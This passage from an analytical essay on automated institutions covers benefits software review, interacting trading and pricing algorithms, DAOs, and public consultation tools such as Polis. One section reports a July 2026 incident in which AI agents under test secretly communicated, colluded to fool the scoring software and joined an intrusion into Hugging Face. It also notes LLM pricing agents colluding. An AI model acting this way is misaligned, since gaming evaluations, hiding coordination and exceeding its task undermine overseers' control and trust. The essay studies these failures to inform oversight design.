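People are most likely to be useful reviewers when they have information the machine lacks. An assessor who has met an 85-year-old at home can see that the software has given her too few hours of care, and a caseworker with a claimant's payslips can see that a debt is wrong. Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to act on what they find.

Reviewers will probably do badly at checking thousands of routine decisions that the machine mostly gets right, especially if they never learn which ones were wrong. They will also have trouble detecting discrimination one case at a time, because a single refusal can look reasonable even when the software refuses one group twice as often as another. An office has to look for discrimination in samples and totals.

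Fraud accusations and refusals of complex claims lie somewhere in between, and a benefits office could test them. It would randomly assign officials to one of four groups:

- officials who see the software's proposal before they decide
- officials who record their own decision first and then see the proposal
- officials who see the proposal first but decide every fifth case without the software
- officials who never use the software

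Researchers would plant known errors in 1 of every 50 proposals and correct them before any letter went out. Each of the first three groups would review about 20,000 proposals, including 400 with planted errors, which is enough to distinguish a 60 percent detection rate from a 50 percent one. They would also count how often officials reversed correct proposals. Every few months, the researchers would switch the software off for a few days and compare everyone's accuracy with the fourth group's.

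The experiment should run for at least two years, since three months in Poland was too short to tell lost skill from lapsed attention. If the first group gets worse while the officials who decide every fifth case by hand stay as accurate as those who never use the software, regular practice is worth paying for. If all three groups that use the software miss most of the planted errors, an official's signature on each refusal protects claimants very little, and the office would do better to spend the money on appeals.

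## What happens when automated systems act mainly on one another?

An official can review a machine's proposals one at a time. Reviewing them this way helps much less when machines respond mainly to other machines, because the harm can come from the combination of their actions.

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking huge sums for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's software seemed to set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software seemed to charge about 1.2706 times the first seller's price, perhaps because the second seller had no copy and would have to buy one. Either rule is reasonable if the competitor's price doesn't change. Together they raised the price by about 27 percent a round, which takes a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The price reached $23.7 million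 before anyone intervened. A limit of $500 in either program would have prevented this.

Nobody was likely to buy the book at that price. People disagree about whether programs in systems that matter also exceed their limits collectively, even when each program stays within its own.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, which were already down, fell by more than another 5 percent within minutes and then quickly recovered, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two US market regulators. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' later account of what happened:

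1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large companies. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Fast automated traders and others bought the first contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fast traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.
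3. By 2:45:28 buyers' remaining orders came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.
4. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.
5. Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

The selling program's rule was risky because it followed trading volume, which other programs affected. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes fast traders passing contracts back and forth. If this raises the volume in a minute from 10,000 contracts to 20,000, a program that sells 9 percent of the volume sells 1,800 instead of 900, even though no new buyer has arrived.

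The fall in prices didn't require any fast trader to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. On the four days studied, the traders whose business was buying and reselling within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could hardly have absorbed 75,000 contracts.

The fifth step is even better evidence that sensible limits can fail together. As prices fell, safety thresholds in many firms' systems led the firms to hold back from trading shares. This protected each firm but left few real buyers, and some trades then took place at placeholder prices, from less than a cent to $100,000.

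Programs that followed the rules were not the only cause, though. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, concluded that there was no single culprit and that economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with adding to the fall by placing orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

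### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million after an error on one server.

In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old code. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter the old code used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and hadn't retested the old code.

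On 1 August the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending trades for them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the server didn't receive this information. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started the old code there too. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades and ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions it didn't want.

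Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the account to anything that could stop trading. If the positions built up at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

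Knight's own faulty software caused its loss, so this is a weaker example of systems failing together than the flash crash. But other firms' programs accepted Knight's trades as fast as it sent them. Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10 percent. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

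### Stopping trade without judging trades

The five-second pause in 2010 is a good example of how people can keep control without judging each trade. They had decided in advance how far a chain of orders could move the price. The limit for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete them. The exchange then set a new price with the kind of auction it holds every morning.

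A pause can fail if it covers only part of a market. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a few shares that afternoon, orders moved to other exchanges, and one of the shares sold for a cent. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, therefore asked regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits everywhere.

American regulators largely did so. Under rules in place since 2013, most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their recent average price during most of the day. If a share stays at the limit for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading it for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes when the main index falls by 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. Prices kept falling for days because the pandemic was real bad news, and a pause in trading couldn't change that.

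Trading halts can also interact. On 24 August 2015 they stopped trading in American shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds that held halted shares. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. The market closed early twice in four days, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the rule.

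Trading halts work well against a sudden shortage of buyers, but less well when people have good reason to sell or can see the halt coming. A benefits office could use the same idea. A limit of five times the usual weekly number of letters would have halted Robodebt, which eventually sent about as many letters each week as had previously been sent in a year. Somebody would still have had to ask why the number had risen before switching the system back on.

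### Pricing software

Programs can also harm people without causing a crash. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when software raises prices above the competitive level without anyone designing it to collude. Each firm may be acting legally, because competition law mostly forbids firms from agreeing on prices, not from charging high ones.

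The best-known simulation is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020). Its sellers used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, records the profits that follow and increasingly repeats what has paid best. The researchers measured the result on a scale from full competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

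With two sellers, the programs gained an average of 85 percent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. If competition would bring them €100,000 a month and monopoly €150,000, they would earn €142,500. The gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The second price cut looks like punishment, which human cartels use to stop members from undercutting one another.

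The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, though, which would take centuries at one price change a day. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its competitors' software behaves.

Assad, Clark and colleagues studied real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. In their 2020 working paper, adoption raised profit margins by 9 percent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent rise adds €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

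This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station run more efficiently. Margins also took about a year to rise, which fits with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't examine how it worked, so the study is strong evidence that prices rose but weaker evidence of why.

Prices may also rise above competitive levels without punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the best price for that model. Suppose two stations, each using a program that ignores the other station, raise their prices on the same day. Each station will lose few customers, so its program will infer that drivers don't mind paying more.

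AI agents based on language models seem to need much less practice. Fish and colleagues found that such agents quickly reached high prices in a simulated market without instructions to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, but that combining different kinds of agents weakened this effect. A difference in model size alone didn't weaken it, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Telling agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, lowered prices.

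*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, contradicts that last result. In its simulated market, a written ban on collusion between competing agents made no reliable difference. When software monitored the agents and imposed penalties set out in public rules, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to under 6 percent. A regulator would be unwise to rely on instructions alone until someone explains the disagreement.

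### Organisations run by code

Some organisations put all their rules into software. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep identical copies of, and it can store programs as well as payments. Once such a program starts, every computer runs it in the same way, and no official can refuse to carry out a step. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses these programs to hold its money and count its members' votes. Members usually get votes by buying tokens.

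The first famous one, The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Members could withdraw their share, but the program paid them before it updated their balance. In June someone used this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly before the balance changed. This moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the total, out of the fund.

The DAO's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the person who took the money could claim to have followed the rules. But the rules also kept withdrawn money in a separate account for about four weeks, which gave people time to respond. In July most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted a new version of the record that returned the ether to investors. A minority refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency.

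People outside The DAO's rules rescued its members, who had no right to demand a rescue. A vote among holders of ether favoured the rescue, but the holders who took part had only about 5 percent of the currency. When a fault in 2017 locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to other users, a proposal to restore the money failed.

Two programs can also work as designed and still do damage together. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion from automated lenders for the few seconds that a single transaction took. The borrower used the loan to buy more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, another organisation of this kind, and then used those votes to approve a transfer of Beanstalk's funds. The borrower repaid the lenders at once and kept roughly $80 million.

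In most such bodies, a few holders can dominate without borrowing tokens. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, reported in 2022 that in several of the ten large organisations it examined, less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. The figure probably overstates how concentrated ownership is, because one address can hold tokens for thousands of an exchange's customers, though the exchange may control the votes. In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer also found high concentration in three organisations. The largest voters had enough power to take control, but they rarely changed an outcome by voting against everyone else.

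### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and began working together to fool the software that scored the tests. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

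Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the group information. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have alone.

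Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active in the group when the intrusion began quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the intrusion as outside their task. They joined partly because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. This resembles the case of the 20 copies of one model that all obey an illegal order. The agents also shared the assumption that the scoring software would check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI hadn't included that check.

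Many of the agents were trying to cheat before they found one another, so the failure didn't come only from their interaction. The arrangements around them also failed, because the test relied on a separation that didn't hold, and nothing stopped the group when it grew from one agent to hundreds.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from the report. They couldn't question the main model involved. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also had no comparison group to show what the agents they were investigating would have done without a way to communicate.

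### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg (2026) opens *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* with this incident and argues that researchers should study the rules governing groups of agents as well as individual models. He draws on three traditions. Institutional political economy studies how rules keep people cooperating when each would gain by letting others do the work. Social epistemology studies how groups arrive at reliable beliefs. He takes from organisational theory the points that an organisation often needs separate units for separate jobs and that people neglect whatever nobody measures.

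He applies the principles to science done by agents.

| Principle | Main human source | Example in a journal for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they share | Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Ostrom; Helen Longino on scientific criticism | Editors keep their role only if they do it well, and others can appeal |
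| Different jobs stay separate | Organisational theory | One process checks whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Judgments are varied and independent | Social epistemology | Reviewers come from different operators and models, and judge before seeing other reviews |
| The group looks for errors and corrects them | Longino | Agents earn credit for repeating studies and challenging results |
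| People set the goals, agents choose the methods | Ostrom; Philip Kitcher on the aims of science | A public body chooses research priorities |
| The rules change as people learn | Ostrom; Donald Campbell on reforms as experiments | Researchers compare rules and revise them |

Törnberg acknowledges that each principle can backfire. For example, agents may write superficial reviews to earn credits, and successful editors may entrench themselves. He also warns that human institutions depend on lasting identities and reputations, whereas anyone can copy or replace an agent. He would therefore hold the people or organisations that operate the agents responsible.

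*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from a complete plan instead. The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four institutions, sixteen in all, including courts, law-making and education, and then divides each institution into four parts. He looked for the resulting 64 items in OpenClaw, a network of independently run AI agents that had grown quickly since late 2025. At most 19 percent of them, or about 12, were present, and he found no working links between the institutions.

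Ruan's list helps identify what is missing, but his score depends on yes-or-no judgments from public documents and can't show that a network needs all 64 items. He accepts that deceptive agents may try to evade the institutions, and treats the scheme as a specification rather than a prediction. He argues for building the institutions early, before habits become hard to change. That is a fair objection to waiting for experiments, although sixteen untested institutions may also be hard to change once built.

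### Which principles have researchers tested?

Törnberg reports no test of any of the seven on AI agents. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that applies five of them, but he describes it as an illustration and gives no results.

Some have support from studies of human groups. Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and proposed design principles that include monitoring and penalties that start small. In 2010, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence mostly supported her principles. But many of those communities were small, and people who cheated couldn't avoid penalties by replacing themselves with copies, as automated systems might.

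Among studies of AI agents, the pricing experiments come closest to testing these conditions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' result supports public rules with monitoring and penalties, which are one part of accountable authority. Different kinds of agents colluded less, which gives some support to variety, although variety in size alone didn't help. Neither experiment tested appeals, separate jobs or goals set by people.

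Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and changing only the rules. This is much harder to do with human societies, which differ in many other ways. Testing every combination of seven principles, each switched on or off, would take 128 arrangements, or 1,280 experiments with ten populations for each. Analysing the results could also be expensive, since METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing to analyse one incident. Researchers would therefore have to start with a few rules and small groups.

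A good first experiment would give agents the same tasks, some of them impossible, in four closed environments that differ only in communication and supervision. In the first, the agents couldn't communicate. In the second, they could communicate freely. In the third, software would monitor their messages and report to people. In the fourth, the software would also stop the whole group when activity outside the assigned tasks passed a set level. Researchers would measure how much useful work each group did and how many agents left their tasks, then repeat the test with a mixture of models. If the automatic stop prevented most of the misconduct without much reducing useful work, the case for letting agents work together under supervision would be much stronger. If agents learned to stay just below the trigger or moved their messages elsewhere, the case for keeping them apart would be much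 stronger. The results might not hold for the next generation of models.

Such tests can show whether a group of agents keeps to its goals but not, as Törnberg points out, whether those goals are legitimate.

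## Can people jointly set the goals of an automated system?

One way to make the goals of an automated institution legitimate, even a publicly owned one, is to let the people it affects choose them. Researchers and governments have tried several ways for large groups to make decisions together, some of which use AI.

### Why adding up preferences is hard

Suppose a benefits office asks three people to rank three goals for its software.

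| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Speed | Accuracy | Low cost |
| Finn | Accuracy | Low cost | Speed |
| Greta | Low cost | Speed | Accuracy |

Eva and Greta prefer speed to accuracy, Eva and Finn prefer accuracy to low cost, and Finn and Greta prefer low cost to speed. Every goal therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the office first votes between speed and accuracy, speed wins and then loses to low cost. If it starts with accuracy and low cost, accuracy wins and then loses to speed, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

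In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of counting can fully remove this kind of problem. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and added two conditions that sound hard to reject. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher, and the group's order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two. Arrow showed that the only methods that meet all these conditions copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's.

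Collective choice is still possible. When three people each rank three goals, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle like the one above. But every method involves a trade-off, and someone has to decide which trade-off to accept.

### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis, an open-source program for online consultations, avoids rankings altogether. Participants see one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit their own for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the program then sorts people into groups:

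1. It records the votes in a large table and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.

Polis can rank statements by how well they do across these groups:

score = product over all groups of (people agreeing + 1) ÷ (people voting + 2)

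The added 1 and 2 set each group's estimate at one half before anyone votes. Here is how two statements would score with a group of 98 voters and a group of 18.

| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay claims within five days" | 80 of 98 | 8 of 18 | 88 | 0.81 × 0.45 = 0.36 |
| "Explain every refusal" | 59 of 98 | 13 of 18 | 72 | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 |

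The second statement ranks higher even though 16 fewer people agree with it. Even one small group can keep a statement from scoring highly by uniting against it, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis.

The result depends on how the program divides people into groups. If all 116 people counted as one group, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.62, and the first statement would win. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis consultations and couldn't reproduce the reported groups from the published data. In 42 of the 112 cases where he could compare the number of groups, the number he calculated from the final votes differed from the number Polis had reported, though he doesn't claim his numbers are better. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the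 mapping technique wasn't designed for yes-or-no data.

Polis also leaves trade-offs unsettled. In Gelauff's data, about 82 percent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. Eva, Finn and Greta might well agree that the office should be fast, accurate and cheap, but the office would still have to choose which of these to put first when they conflict.

### Taiwan's consultations

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, which volunteers set up after a government minister asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss national issues. Small and colleagues report that vTaiwan dealt with Uber, Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. The Uber consultation took place in 2015, and the government issued new rules for app-based taxis in 2016.

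By 2018 vTaiwan's organisers counted 26 issues and said that more than 80 percent of them (at least 21) had led to decisive government action. These are the organisers' own figures, and "action" may fall well short of what participants agreed on. The government had no legal duty to follow the results.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that writes statements for a group instead of collecting them from participants. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each participant writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes in an election and shows people the winners. Participants then rank those statements and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system writes new versions.

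Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a machine that writes group statements with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements and could earn a bonus if the others preferred them. Participants chose the machine's statement over the member's 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage over amateur writers.

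In one series of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't increase when people only read each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the revised statements gave them a weight of 36 percent.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, matched to the UK population, for three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers measured opinions at the end of the sessions, so they can't say how long the changes lasted.

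The system's counting method prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but Arrow's theorem still applies, so adding a third statement can change which of the other two wins. The model that drafts the statements therefore has some of the power of a person who sets the order of votes.

A follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), considers how to include more than five people. They worry that statements for very large groups might be bland, and that nobody could easily check a summary of 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one is left. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

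This makes the process easier to check but creates another risk. If every stage followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could decide for everyone. The Habermas Machine looks for compromises, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but researchers would need to test for it.

### Letting people vote on an AI's rules

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Raphael Koster and colleagues, describes an AI that designed a rule for sharing money. People played an investment game in groups of four. They could keep their coins or put them into a common fund that grew, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

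The choice of rule matters a lot when some players start with more. Suppose one player has ten coins and puts in five, while three others have two coins each and put in both. If the fund grows by 60 percent, there are 17.6 coins to share.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

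Koster and colleagues trained the AI on simulated players who behaved like real ones, and rewarded it for winning their votes. The rule it found reduced the initial inequality and penalised people who contributed little. Real players tried it alongside rules that people had designed, and most voted for the AI's rule.

This is good evidence that an AI can find a rule that people like in a simple game. It also shows a danger, because an AI rewarded for votes can learn to take from a minority. Three poorer players can always outvote one richer player, and in a benefits system the minority might be claimants with irregular incomes. In a 2025 study of a similar game, Koster and colleagues examined what their AI had learned and wrote a simpler rule they could explain. Players preferred the simpler rule, which suggests that an office could use AI to look for rules and still publish one that claimants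 understand.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its AI models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to compare possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write one through Polis. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They then took the statements with the highest Polis scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

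*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The Polis formula addresses much of this objection. The program found two groups, and the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. Since neither group's share can be more than 1, estimated agreement had to be at least 72.3 percent in both. But this protects only minorities that the program identifies as a group. People with disabilities, for example, might be spread across both groups and unable to block a statement in either.

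Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested, and the two did about equally well in maths and language. But the researchers had no direct way to check whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) tested this with other constitutions and found that models followed prohibitions better than instructions to behave in a certain way. That is a concern because over half of the public's principles describe desired behaviour.

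The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, so the public chose the list but not what should happen when being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### A million votes in Bowling Green

From 14 February to 17 March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked people what they wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. Apolitical, a website for public servants, reports that anyone who lived, worked or spent time there could answer. The county used Polis for the votes, and Google's Sensemaker, an AI tool, sorted the ideas by theme and measured agreement.

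The *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (BG 2050 Initiative, 2026) reports that nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and over a million votes. On average, each resident voted on around 125 ideas, or 3 percent of the total. A co-founder of the firm that helped to run the consultation told StateScoop that the more successful such exercises are, the harder it is to act on the results. AI probably helped a lot with acting on them in this case.

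Eight groups of local volunteers then combined the answers with their own analysis. In April 2026 they presented nine priority initiatives to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body. One includes developing the riverfront, an idea that the county's head told Bowling Green Daily News had received over 80 percent positive feedback. It is hard to say how much the votes mattered, since local leaders might have recommended this anyway.

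### Who writes the question, and who answers it

The organisers of each of these projects chose the question. Huang and colleagues asked Americans how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build one. Warren County asked residents what they wanted, which is an easier question than what they would give up to pay for it.

Participants add their own statements, which limits the organisers' control over the agenda, but organisers still influence it. In Gelauff's consultations, organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements, which made up a median of 18 percent of the final list. They also rejected about 45 percent of all the statements participants submitted, although the share was far lower in the typical consultation. Participants had passed on the rejected statements unusually often but hadn't disagreed with them significantly more, which suggests that moderators were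 mostly removing unclear or irrelevant ideas rather than unpopular ones.

The choice of participants is a bigger problem. Nearly 8,000 people took part in Warren County, a remarkable turnout, but they were volunteers and made up only about 5 percent of the population. Huang and colleagues used a representative sample but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. A consultation on automating benefits could therefore miss many of the people who object most.

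Random selection and payment can solve part of this. But if 1 percent of claimants have irregular incomes, a random panel of 200 claimants will include about two of them, so an office would have to recruit more of them on purpose. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives take part for people who lack the time. This would reduce the effort of taking part, but participants would need a way to check what their representatives said.

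### Does the model steer the result?

A model that summarises opinions could also sway the people whose opinions it summarises. In sessions with 200 people, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no significant link between the positions the machine's statements favoured and the positions groups moved towards. Opinions also converged when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the machine's writing probably wasn't the main cause of the convergence.

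That is reassuring but not conclusive. The estimated link was positive, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. The test also measured only how far each statement leaned for or against a proposal, so it wouldn't detect a summary that left out an inconvenient third option.

Other critics object to seeking agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the description is fair. Such a statement works well as advice, but it is little help to an office that has to set a target. The office might also get a statement like "spend responsibly and treat everyone with respect", which would allow almost any target.

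An office could guard against a model steering the choice of goals by having two unrelated models summarize the same opinions and publishing both summaries next to the original answers. If the summaries led to different goals, people would have to settle the difference themselves.

### How often was anyone bound?

No government or company in these five cases committed itself in advance to carrying out whatever people decided.

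| Case | What happened to the result | Did an authority have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan | Government acted on many issues, by the organisers' count | No |
| Habermas Machine | Researchers published it | No authority took part |
| Democratic AI | Researchers published it | No authority took part |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic trained a research model and later adopted one principle | No |
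| Bowling Green | Volunteers used it in their recommendations | No |

The research model comes closest to a system whose goals people set jointly, since the public's principles shaped how it worked. But Anthropic kept control of its products and chose which principle to adopt.

A promise may not be enough either. In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit a citizens' assembly's climate proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. After the assembly made 149 proposals, he rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others.

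Governments have decent reasons for refusing to be bound by these consultations. Volunteers who make up 5 percent of a county have no right to decide for the rest. Polis also identifies people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can vote again. This is acceptable for collecting ideas but not for a binding vote. A binding consultation needs much stricter rules about who takes part than these had.

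### From advising an office to governing it

A benefits office could test whether a public panel can set a real target. The office's automated agent might settle claims in five days with 3 percent of decisions wrong, or in ten days with 2 percent wrong. With 100,000 claims a year, the slower option would prevent 1,000 wrong decisions but make every claimant wait five more days. The panel would choose between the two options, and a regulation would require the office to use the chosen target for a year unless parliament publicly voted to overrule it.

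The office should use two separate panels, with different people writing the background material and different models summarising the discussion. If both panels choose the same target by a wide margin, the choice probably reflects what the public wants rather than how the office ran the process. A narrow majority would be weak evidence, because with 500 people on each panel the margin of error is over 4 percentage points, so 52 percent in one panel could easily be 48 percent in the other. The office would also need to recruit extra claimants with irregular incomes and report their choice separately, so that parliament could see whether the majority was deciding at their expense.

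Researchers would then check whether waiting times and errors changed as the panels intended, and compare the results with those of similar offices whose managers set the target. They would need to repeat this for several years and give the panels harder choices, including some about spending. They would learn the most when the panels chose something the minister disliked. If the office still changed the agent's target and the agent met it, people outside the government would have governed part of a working institution. If the minister avoided carrying out the panels' decision, the panels would still only be giving advice.

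## What makes an automated institution answerable?

Even if the public has chosen a benefits agent's target, a claimant whose payment stops by mistake needs someone to explain the mistake and correct it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 definitions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Broadly, the definitions the paper compares describe a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to another, who can judge the explanation and impose consequences.

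Suppose Marta receives €900 a month in benefits. An agent at the benefits office finds a tax record showing that a café paid her €1,400 in March. It infers that she has an undeclared job and suspends her payment. But she earned the money in January, before she claimed benefits, and the café paid her late. Nine safeguards could prevent this mistake or limit the damage, and some apply long before the agent opens her file.

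### The mandate and the impact assessment

Someone has to authorise the agent to suspend payments. In a public mandate, a law or regulation sets out the grounds on which the agent may act, its target and its method, so a minister can't quietly add a savings target. The Cabinet proposal for Robodebt didn't mention income averaging. Leaving it out would have been harder if a published mandate had to describe the method.

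A mandate can still fail because of a vague word. If the regulation allows suspension for "undeclared income", somebody has to decide whether that means money a claimant earned during the month or money she received, and Marta's case depends on that decision.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is meant to reveal such problems in advance. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment covers how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if things go wrong. An office that listed people with late or irregular wages might write a rule for them before anyone lost money. But the office assesses itself, and though it must send the results to a regulator, it doesn't have to wait for approval.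 The EU has also postponed this duty to December 2027.

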